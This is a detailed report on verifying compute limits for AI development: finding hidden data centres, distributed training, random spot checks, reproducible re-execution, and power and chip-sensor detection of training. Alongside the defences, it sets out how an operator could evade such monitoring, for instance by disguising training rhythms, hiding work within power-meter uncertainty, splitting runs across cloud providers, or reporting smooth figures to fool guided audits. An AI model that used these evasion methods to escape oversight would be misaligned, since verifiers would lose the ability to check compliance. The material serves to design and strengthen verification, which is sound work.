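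Heat sensors would probably miss a running underwater site except in shallow, calm water, but building one would be more conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships, which normally broadcast their positions, can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think a violator would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised building on land. Watching construction has the same advantage there, because digging and deliveries may reveal much more than the finished site.

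People can reveal a secret site that sensors miss, and the more people who know about it, the more likely a report becomes. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 18 percent with 20 people and 99 percent with 500. These numbers are invented, and a state would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. Still, the example shows why violators would want to limit the number of people involved as well as the size of their buildings.

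Wasil and colleagues suggest combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. If five independent methods each missed half of all hidden sites, together they would miss only about 3 percent. In practice they would miss many of the same sites, because a small data centre uses less power, needs fewer staff and leaves fewer purchase records. Combining methods therefore helps most with large sites, where at least one is likely to work. For small sites, the verifier must rely on having counted the chips before they disappeared. A right to inspect undeclared buildings, which inspectors in Iraq lacked before 1991, is valuable when a tip or a mismatch in the records suggests where to look.

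### Training across many small sites

A violator can spread its hidden chips across several sites. In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange results after every step, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. The DiLoCo (distributed low-communication) family of training methods lets each site train its own copy of the model and average its changes with the other sites' only occasionally. Exchanging every 50 steps cuts communication about 50-fold, and compressing the data cuts it further.

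These methods have advanced quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, cites start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The training run for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in 2026, compressed its exchanges 146-fold with hardly any loss of quality, and its chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing instead of waiting for data.

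*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses results like these to simulate much larger runs. The simulated violator has two years, a consumer internet connection and sites that each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s. The strictest published treaty proposal would make owners register any cluster above that size. The last column of the table gives the size of an efficient single-data-centre run that would produce an equally good model.

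| Threshold exceeded | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Spreading out the chips becomes very inefficient at the largest scale. At the speed assumed earlier, completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years would take about 4,000 chips in one place, compared with 75,000 spread across small sites. Part of the loss occurs because copies of the model trained on different data diverge, so averaging them wastes some of the work. Each site also has too little memory for a large model, so the violator has to either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or split each copy between sites, which slows training.

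The difficulty of detecting distributed training therefore depends on the threshold. A verifier with good production records would probably notice 75,000 missing chips, and whoever hid them would have to run thousands of sites without a leak. But the same verifier could easily overlook 544 chips, let alone 32. According to Epoch AI, one seller in China told the *New York Times* about a single order of 2,000 chips. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so its exact figures are uncertain, and better methods could reduce the losses. It also models the large initial run, which is harder to distribute than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

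A violator could use larger sites too. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that splits 100,000 H100s evenly among 20 data centres. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes but less than the 10 MW at which satellite searches become reliable. Even if the run cost 30 percent more than in one data centre, a state could easily afford it. A developer could also rent the chips, dividing one run among several cloud providers so that none sees enough to report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Because this requires no hidden building, a regulator would have to compare the providers' customer records to detect it.

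One response is to require owners to register clusters that exceed a memory threshold, in addition to those that exceed a speed threshold. This would stop violators from getting around the speed limit by choosing chips with unusually large memories. *The Closing Window* also considers lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, which would bring many more owners under supervision, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, which a competent violator might disguise.

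The sceptic Mueller, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and says nobody could realistically control it. Counting chips partly answers this objection, because spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to find but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. This works only while serious training requires specialised chips from a few known factories. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will work with very little loss, and they still consider verification possible if it covers small data centres as well as large ones.

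### Which chips count

The verifier must also decide which hardware belongs in the total. If it leaves out a type of chip that can train large models, it may report 100 percent coverage and still miss most of what a violator could use. Harack and colleagues write that negotiators could begin with the newest AI chips, of which there were a few million in 2025, then add earlier generations and possibly consumer graphics cards.

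It makes sense to start with the newest chips, because they do the most work per site and some have security features that help with verification, but covering only those would leave a large gap. In the simulation of distributed training, the violator's best choice was often the A100, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100, which is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Chips that companies replace also enter the second-hand market, so a register that ignored old chips would leave more computing power unmonitored each year.

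Consumer graphics cards are harder to include because there are far more of them, many are in games consoles and home computers, and tracking them would intrude on people's privacy. Harack and colleagues think these cards are unlikely to play a key role in creating the most capable models, because specialised chips have such an advantage, especially in large concentrations. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves them out of its analysis. Scher and Thiergart are less sure that leaving them out will remain safe, since cryptocurrency miners have shown that people can pool large amounts of scattered hardware. But they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt to do the same for a large training run.

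The definition of an AI chip needs regular revision. American export controls have used criteria such as total performance, performance relative to chip size, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. The government had to revise its first version as chips changed. Manufacturers can also design chips that fall just below a fixed limit, and buyers can make up for the lower speed by using more of them.

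Verifying rules on using models requires monitoring more hardware and more sites than verifying rules on training them. *Beyond Training* points out that many small inference sites could together do as much computing as one large deployment, with each site too small to detect. If someone runs a published model on a home computer, there is no data centre to inspect and no network operator who could report it.

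## How small a sample of the work can suffice

A verifier that can see all of a developer's chips still cannot examine everything the chips do, but it can divide the work into units of equal size, such as short stretches of a training run, and check a random sample. How many units it has to check depends mainly on how many a violation would involve.

Call that number k. The verifier checks each unit with probability p, and a check on a forbidden unit recognises the violation with probability q. Each forbidden unit then has a chance of pq of giving the violator away and a chance of 1 − pq of escaping. The violation stays hidden only if all k units escape, so if the checks are independent,

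detection probability = 1 − (1 − pq)^k

If the verifier checks 5 percent of units and recognises four in five of the violations it checks, it has a 4 percent chance (pq) of detecting a violation that touches a single unit and an 87 percent chance of detecting one that touches 50.

Nuclear inspectors use a version of this formula for a fixed stock of items. If a store holds N containers and a thief would have to empty k of them, the number to check is roughly

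n = N × (1 − β^(1/k))

where β is the chance of missing the theft that the inspectors will accept. Take a store with 1,000 containers, each holding 0.5 kg of plutonium. A thief needs 16 of them to collect the significant quantity of 8 kg. For a detection probability of 90 percent, β is 0.1 and n is about 134, so the inspectors can leave almost seven containers in eight alone.

The thief could instead take 8 grams from each of the 1,000 containers. Any container the inspector checked would then be short, but the inspector would need an instrument that can detect a loss of 1.6 percent. Violators often face this choice between a few large falsifications, which are easy to recognise but unlikely to be sampled, and many small ones, which are likely to be sampled but hard to recognise.

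### Small violations need large samples

The table divides AI work into units of 10^21 FLOP, each about a month's work for one chip at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. It assumes that a check always recognises a violation (q = 1) and that the verifier wants a 95 percent chance of detection. The last column shows how many chips the verifier would need to repeat the sampled work of a developer with 100,000 chips, if repeating a unit takes as much computing as the original.

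| Size of violation | Units it touches | Share of units to check | Chips needed for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1 | 95% | 95,000 |

The sample size therefore depends on the smallest violation the verifier needs to catch. At this developer, about 38 checks a year are enough to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP. The number rises to about 37,000 for a run of 10^23 FLOP, which might be enough to fine-tune a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. If even a single forbidden unit matters, the verifier has to check almost all of them.

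Smaller units reduce the computation needed for checking. If the verifier divides the work into pieces of 10^20 FLOP, the run of 10^23 FLOP spans 1,000 of them. The verifier still needs about the same number of checks, but each one is a tenth of the size. However, the developer has to record ten times as many boundaries between units, and every check has some fixed overhead, such as loading the saved weights.

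The number of checks needed also depends on the developer's size. If the developer had ten times as many chips, the same forbidden run would be a tenth as large a share of its work, and the verifier would need ten times as many checks to find it. Size stops mattering only if the rule concerns a share of the work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 random checks give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1 percent of its inference records, however many records there are. Repeating 3,200 typical requests would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind one day's traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models. But 0.1 percent of that day's computing is still about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. If the business grows and the number of checks doesn't, the violation that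 can go undetected on a given day grows too.

### Tracing a chip's work to a training run

Compute caps pose a difficulty that the table does not show. Each unit of 10^21 FLOP in a forbidden run is lawful by itself, and only the total breaks the rule. For q to be close to 1, the verifier must be able to tell from one unit which run it belonged to and how large that run was.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to verify compliance from a small sample of the work. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with enough information about the data, settings and intermediate weights to show how the run had produced the weights in the snapshot. The scheme also relies on governments tracking the supply of chips.

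Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer for the matching transcripts. They would re-run parts of each transcript to check whether it is genuine. A logged snapshot with no valid transcript is evidence of a hidden run, and a valid transcript shows how much computing the run used. The transcript must also account for the weights the run started from. Otherwise, a developer could split one forbidden run into ten lawful ones, each starting where the last stopped.

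Suppose a forbidden run occupies 4,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips for three months, and the logs go back that far. By the sampling formula, inspecting 74 random chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that took part. A violator could try to avoid detection by doing the same run on 1,000 chips over a year. A single inspection of 74 chips would then find it only about half the time, but four quarterly inspections, each with a new random draw of 74, would bring the probability back to 95 percent. With quarterly inspections, running more slowly would therefore delay discovery without making it less likely.

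These numbers are small enough for physical inspections, but they depend on equipment that is hard to provide. The firmware has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Someone must also re-run the transcripts without leaking them. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust to do this "a tall order".

### Spot checks inside a training run

Some of the most detailed figures on spot-checking come from a commercial setting, where a client pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model that the client is not allowed to see. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system built for this setting. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps.

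During training, the cloud company saves the values that pass between blocks and sends the client a hash of each. The client later picks some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter, re-runs each chosen block from its saved inputs and compares the result with the saved outputs. The client learns whether the two match but never sees the weights.

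Jin and colleagues found that recording made training 11 to 28 percent slower for a model with 14 billion parameters and 18 to 36 percent slower for one with 8 billion. The smallest blocks slowed training the most. Checking one block of the larger model took between 30 seconds and two minutes and needed no AI chips. Storage may be a bigger obstacle. Training the larger model on 2,048 examples produced at least 179 gigabytes of records. At that rate, a run on a billion examples would produce nearly 90 petabytes, and frontier models are much larger.

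They also calculated detection probabilities for several kinds of cheating on the 8-billion-parameter model, using blocks of four layers by eight steps:

| What the cloud company does | Blocks the client checks | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
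| Poisons 10% of the training data | 10%, all where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Skipping steps is easy to catch because it falsifies every block those steps should have filled. Altering a tenth of the weights at a single step affects only one block, so the client has to check half the grid for a 50 percent chance of finding it. If the blocks are half as deep, the same alteration affects two blocks, and checking half the grid gives a 75 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

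The rows on poisoned data show how much a verifier gains from knowing where a violation must leave evidence. Data enter the model in about an eighth of the grid's blocks, so a targeted sample of 10 percent of all blocks can cover most of them. In a random sample twice as large, most of the checks fall on other blocks.

A verifier could also use the developer's own records to decide where to look. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses two measurements that training already produces: the change in the model's error from step to step and the size of each update to the weights. The system checks the most unusual steps more heavily and draws the rest of its sample from the whole run. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) were among the unusual ones, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates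 was.

With samples large enough for at least a 90 percent chance of selecting a false step, a complete audit using guided checking took 49 and 67 percent less time than one using random sampling in two tests with false learning rates. It took 38 percent longer when the skipped updates looked normal. Xia and colleagues set these sample sizes using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real verifier would not have. A developer that knows the scoring rule can also report smooth figures to evade the checks. Guided checks are therefore a useful supplement, but the verifier shouldn't rely on them for its minimum detection probability.

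### Getting the same answer twice

Both systems re-run work and compare results, so rounding is a problem again. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and most AI software has a setting for this. It is reproducible, in the paper's sense, if it gives exactly the same result on different hardware. A verifier that can't use the developer's machines, or identical ones, needs reproducibility.

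The order of addition is only one reason why different hardware gives different results. Some chips also round once where others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's by default do not. The same starting value for random numbers produces different sequences on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, wrote software that makes all hardware follow one convention for each of these, though it runs somewhat slower. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published the data, the code and a saved copy of the model from every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches.

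They recommend that many volunteers check separate steps until together they have checked the entire run, because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. This case is in the bottom row of the first table, where only near-complete checking works.

For inference, exact agreement may not require special software. Cankaya ran models on widely used programs without settings for determinism, and found that repeated runs agreed bit for bit if five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the weights, the division of work between chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. The first four rarely change, so the operator only has to keep a log of the batch size. Some models that store their weights as compressed integers were exceptions, because parallel parts of the chip add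 their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so a verifier might not need AI chips.

Cankaya's experiments suggest that inference can be reproduced exactly if the operator records the right details, although *IMMACULATE* (2026), published four months earlier, describes exact reproduction as infeasible because of "unavoidable numerical non-determinism". *IMMACULATE*'s method only tests whether results stay within an allowed distance of a reference model. There is less evidence that training can be reproduced exactly. Cankaya did not test training, where some common operations add numbers in an unpredictable order, though deterministic alternatives exist. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but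 a frontier training run uses thousands of chips and much larger models.

The dispute matters because a tolerance can let violations go undetected. When Jin and colleagues checked inference in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, the rounding differences in honest runs were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to make the model give a wrong answer, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. Storing the numbers at higher precision solved the problem but makes computation slower. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) expresses the same concern in its title, for AI workflows whose outputs vary between runs.

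Tolerances also lead to false alarms. If each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a verifier making 38 checks a year would get at least one in about one year in three. A verifier making 37,000 checks would have to investigate about 370 false alarms a year. An exact comparison avoids most false alarms, because an honest record that includes all the necessary details always matches.

### When the formula overstates detection

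A random sample can find violations only among the units on the verifier's list, so it misses undeclared hardware and unrecorded jobs on declared chips. To address unrecorded jobs, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes hashing the data on every cable that leaves the cluster, so that an auditor can later demand any part of it. A hidden job could still run, but its results shouldn't be able to leave through those cables unrecorded.

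An operator could also declare that a job took a day when it needed only half a day, and use the remaining time for something forbidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines a verifier with a power meter, the operator's declarations and the ability to re-run declared work. In its case study, re-running work gives almost no extra protection against covert work unless the verifier also has sensors on site.

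The selection must also be unpredictable. A verifier that always examined the first 3 percent of each run would have no chance of finding a violation in the remaining 97 percent, regardless of the formula's result. Auditors who choose what to examine by interest or habit are not drawing a random sample either. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the developer first seals its records with a hash. The auditor then chooses the steps using a random number from a public source that publishes new ones at regular intervals. This prevents the developer from knowing the choice in advance and the auditor from influencing it.

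Jin and colleagues warn that if checks begin before training ends, a cloud company can watch when and where they occur and cheat where the client seems not to look. They advise waiting until training is over, which improves the odds of detection but lets a forbidden run finish first.

Checks can easily stop being independent. Suppose a verifier picks, for convenience, 3 percent of days and checks everything the chips did on them. A violator that completes its 100 forbidden units in one day then has a 3 percent chance of being caught, instead of 95 percent with independent checks. Dependence can also help the verifier. In Xia and colleagues' system, an auditor re-running one step has to start from the last saved copy of the model and repeat every step in between. If the developer saves a copy every ten steps and falsifies the third, a check on any step from the third to the tenth will expose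 it, so the verifier has eight chances to catch one false step.

A weakness shared by all the checks limits detection more than bad luck in sampling does. If there is a 5 percent chance that the developer has found a way to fool the checking method, and so every check, then adding more checks cannot raise the detection probability above 95 percent.

Finally, re-execution can detect only false statements. It can show that a developer trained a model on the data it declared, but not whether a rule allowed that training. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the developer declares, because every check on such data would pass. To enforce a ban on a training method, someone has to examine what the declared code does, and q then depends partly on that person's judgement.

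### How much detection is enough to deter

The 90 and 95 percent targets used so far are conventions. Game theorists ask instead what probability would make a violation a bad bet. In the simplest inspection game, a violator gains G if it escapes and loses L if the verifier catches it. With a detection probability of D, its expected return is

(1 − D) × G − D × L

Cheating loses money on average when the probability of detection, D, exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss if caught. If a company could save $1 million by skipping a safety test and would lose $19 million in fines and contracts if caught, skipping the test loses money on average once the probability of detection is above 5 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the gain equals the loss, and to 99 percent if the gain is 99 times the loss.

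When the gains from cheating are very large, the probability of detection needed to deter it approaches certainty. A state that expects a forbidden AI model to give it a decisive military advantage may regard any likely sanction as small in comparison. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the required detection probability also rose steeply when cheating became more likely to succeed.

False alarms raise the threshold further because they make compliance less rewarding. If a compliant party has a probability f of suffering the loss anyway, the threshold becomes (G + fL)/(G + L). When gain and loss are equal, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent raises the threshold from 50 to 55 percent.

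Checks cost money, so a verifier that is sure of compliance will be tempted to skip them. A developer that expects this once again has a reason to cheat. An agreement can remove the verifier's temptation by fixing the sampling rate in advance and keeping secret only which work will be checked.

When a violation touches many units, stronger deterrence requires relatively few additional checks. The run of 10^23 FLOP, for example, touches 100 units. If the gain equals the loss, the verifier has to check 0.7 percent of units. If the gain is 99 times the loss, it has to check 4.5 percent. At 999 times, it has to check 6.7 percent, which is only about ten times as many units as when the gain and loss are equal.

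A weakness shared by every check is much harder to overcome. If there is a 5 percent chance that the method misses every violation, then even checking every unit can't deter a developer whose gain from undetected cheating is more than 19 times its loss from being caught. Adding a second method with different weaknesses would help more than enlarging the sample. If the second method also had a 5 percent chance of missing every violation, and the two failed independently, both would fail only one time in 400, and the limit would rise from 19 times the loss to 399.

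## What each kind of observation can show

To choose a second method with different weaknesses, a verifier has to know what each method reveals and how someone could fool it. Methods also differ in what they can check. If a developer has declared that a cluster only serves customers, the verifier may check whether the chips are training a model. It may also check whether they are doing only the declared work, which would expose undeclared scientific computing as well as hidden training. If the developer is allowed to train, the verifier has to check whether the training obeyed the rule, for example by staying under a compute cap or leaving out forbidden data.

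Meters can help identify training and undeclared work. To find out whether training complied with a rule, the verifier usually needs a reliable count of operations, or access to the code, data or model.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it may expose | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the building or rack | Whether a large job has the rhythm of training; a rough ceiling on total computing | How busy the site is | Its own meter, and that nothing behind the meter smooths the load |
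| Current in one chip's power cables | Whether that chip is training or departing from its declared work | Possibly the design of a model | Its own probe, and whoever guards it |
| Counters inside the chip | Much the same, with added readings such as memory use and temperature | Little about the content of the work | The chip and the software that reports the readings |
| Network traffic | From its volume, how chips work together; from its content, much of what they computed | Weights and users' data, if the content is readable | The monitoring devices, and that no other connections exist |
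| Logged code and data | Whether declared training followed the rule | Trade secrets and personal data | That the logs are true and complete |
| Direct access to the model | How the model behaves | The model's abilities, and perhaps its weights | That this is the model the developer uses |

Evidence lower in the table generally reveals more about compliance but also exposes more secrets. The same trade-off has limited inspections in arms control.

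### The rhythm of training in a building's power

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results before the next step. Their power draw rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, roughly once a second. Inference usually lacks this rhythm because users' requests start and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter at the facility's power supply could detect the rhythm.

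The researchers simulated a data centre in which one large job accounted for 90 percent of the computing load's peak power, while eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. For each test they generated 200 five-minute recordings in which the large job was training and 200 in which it was running inference. Real training runs slow down and speed up as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the detection method had to follow a drifting rhythm. The researchers adapted one from sonar and searches for gravitational waves, and set its alarm level to give a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

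When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected every run at low and moderate drift and 96 percent at the highest drift. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent at moderate drift.

The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, which would be enough for adding up energy use, the detection rate dropped to 33 percent.

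Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training, at 46 settings. The method still detected at least 95 percent of recordings at 43 settings. The most effective disguises made the training schedule irregular, and the best one hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. It did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each calculation. In a test with a 30-million-parameter model, training with this disguise took 93 percent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result. Another version hid fewer recordings and took 267 percent more compute.

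Since a real run lasts much longer than five minutes, they also combined the evidence from a whole day, this time with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. They caught 87 percent of the best-disguised runs within the day. The others escaped because the chance of detection depended on each run's own rhythm, so the five-minute windows were not independent chances to catch it. A run flagged in 27 percent of a day's 288 windows would produce about 78 flags, compared with about three at an honest facility, and would almost certainly be caught. But some runs triggered flags in only 1 or 2 percent of windows, about as often as inference did. For 25 of the 200 runs, this test would probably never have raised an alarm, however long the verifier watched.

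The operator in this experiment would therefore have had to nearly double its compute for about a one in eight chance of escaping detection for a day. The compute estimate is uncertain because it comes from a very small model and a limited search for disguises.

The detection rates come entirely from simulation. The simulated training is based on published power measurements, but the researchers devised the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They also considered only training in which the chips work in step. A training run that avoids this would not produce the rhythm they looked for.

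Even a clear rhythm doesn't prove that a model is being trained. Large batches of inference can repeat on a regular schedule, and so can a chip's power management. Fine-tuning, which the operator may be allowed to do, has a rhythm too. Energy storage between the chips and the meter can also hide training by smoothing out the signal, though an operator may have installed it for the sake of the electricity grid. The verifier could place a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself.

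### How much hidden work a power reading allows

A verifier might also try to use power draw to measure how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same three researchers, examines how much work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter while also doing all the work it declared.

The main difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, and the chip's clock speed and voltage. For 16-bit work on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, the researchers measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A verifier who doesn't know the true cost has to accept anything up to 2.19 as honest. If the declared work really cost 1.10, the other half of that energy could have paid for hidden work. The power the chip uses apart from its calculations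 also varies, which leaves more room:

hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in other energy use) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. The researchers assumed that a hidden operation uses at least 0.51 picojoules and can run twice as fast as a declared one, because it might use a smaller number format. If declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the uncertainty in its energy use leaves room for hidden work equal to 90 percent of the chip's full capacity (0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51). The uncertainty in other energy use adds 26 percent, for a total of 116 percent. The free time gives the same limit, because running at double speed for the remaining 58 percent of the time also comes to 116 percent. At any other level of declared use, one of the two limits is below 116 percent.

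In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden operations amounting to 1.16 times what the chip could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else. This upper bound assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the violator at once. When the researchers tried to hide work on a real chip, they managed 0.41 of its capacity, so the most an operator could hide is between 0.41 and 1.16 times that capacity.

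The verifier can confirm the declared work by rerunning it on its own hardware and measuring the energy used. This lowers the ceiling because it removes much of the uncertainty about how much energy the work took. The researchers assume that differences between the two sets of hardware leave an uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules per operation, down from 1.09. The ceiling then drops to 0.34.

This only works if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, since the same calculation uses a different amount of energy at a different speed. No deployable method can observe that speed from outside. Unless the verifier knows the speed, the ceiling stays at about 1.

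The table shows how the ceiling falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. For each ceiling, the last column gives the shortest time in which hidden work on 10,000 A100s could add up to 10^25 FLOP.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Ceiling on hidden work, as a share of capacity | Shortest time for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the amount and number format of declared work | 1.16 | 32 days |
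| Also the energy cost of declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Also that hidden work costs as much as real language-model calculations | 0.071 | 17 months |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout, which narrows its other energy use | 0.059 | 21 months |

The biggest reduction after re-execution comes from assuming that a violator would run useful computation, which takes more energy per operation. The figure of 0.51 picojoules is for operations that compute nothing useful. When the researchers ran real text through part of a language model, each operation used about five times as much energy. But they tested only two configurations, and a violator might find one that uses less.

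The times in the table are also rough. The paper measured single chips and gives no upper limit on hidden work across a whole facility, where an operator could distribute declared work among the chips to hide as much as possible. But the table counts every hidden operation as useful for training, which makes the times too short.

A low energy total can prove that a developer kept to a compute cap only if the verifier divides it by the lowest possible energy per operation rather than the average. For these chips, using 0.51 picojoules instead of 2.19 raises the estimate of possible computing to more than four times as much.

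### Sensors at the chip

A sensor on one chip can detect details that are lost in a whole building's power draw. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

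They used these recordings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It correctly labelled recordings as training, inference or something else 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its examples. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power while the chip updated the model's weights, a step that inference does not include. The chip draws less power during this step because the speed of the memory limits it.

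Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 examples of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It recognised at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the weight update itself raised this to at least 98 percent. They designed the rule after seeing which disguise the classifier did worst on, so it might do less well against a new disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

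The verifier can own the probe, so it doesn't have to rely on readings from the operator's software. But it needs physical access to the hardware, and probably someone on site to protect the probe. Privacy is also a concern because other researchers have recovered the designs and weights of AI models from similar measurements. A slower probe might expose less, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well when they kept only one reading in every 256.

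Attaching a probe to every chip in a large cluster would take a lot of work, so a verifier might probe only a random sample, like the 74 chips in the previous section's example. But if the operator could see where the probes were, it could keep forbidden work away from them. To prevent this, the verifier would have to move the probes without warning, or put identical boxes on many chips and leave most of the boxes empty.

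Chips also have their own sensors, so the verifier would not have to install anything. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine built-in counters, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and reading the counters did not measurably slow the chips.

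The researchers tested the classifier's resistance to disguise over five rounds. In each round, they devised new disguises against the current classifier and then retrained it on them. In the last round, they assumed that the evader knew exactly how the classifier worked. In that round, it detected 43 to 87 percent of training under disguises it had not yet learned, and 100 percent after they retrained it on examples of those disguises.

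The false-alarm rate would be a problem in a large data centre. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the 30-second windows that contained no training. At that rate, 10,000 chips that never trained a model would produce nearly 900,000 false flags a day. A verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or wait for several flags in a row, but either change would make it miss more short bursts of training.

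An operator that controls the software can also report invented readings, or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold against such an operator only with three protections. The chip must read the counters in a way the operator can't alter. It must sign the readings with a key held in hardware, so that nobody can replace or replay them. It must also check at start-up that the monitoring software is genuine. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tamper-resistant counters and monitoring software with these guarantees do not yet exist.

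### Checking work against its declaration

Both classifiers had to learn from examples of training, and they did worst against disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried recording only permitted work and flagging anything that looked different, so the verifier doesn't have to predict how a violator will disguise its training.

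Kimpson used a current probe to record 23.4 hours of activity on one H200. The declared work consisted of reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A program learned what this work looked like and flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. Kimpson then ran the program as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings in which short bursts of training alternated with inference. It detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, although in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the burst began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but most of that time was idle and less than half an hour was inference, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip could be much higher.

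The monitor's accuracy depends on recordings of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chips. If the recordings leave something out, the monitor can fail in an obvious way. For instance, a monitor trained only on recordings of answer generation raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. Kimpson used some recordings to define normal work and others to set the alarm level. When only the second set included idle time, the alarm level rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts of training. It also raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working well. A small amount of training in the recordings could cause the monitor to miss training in a similar way.

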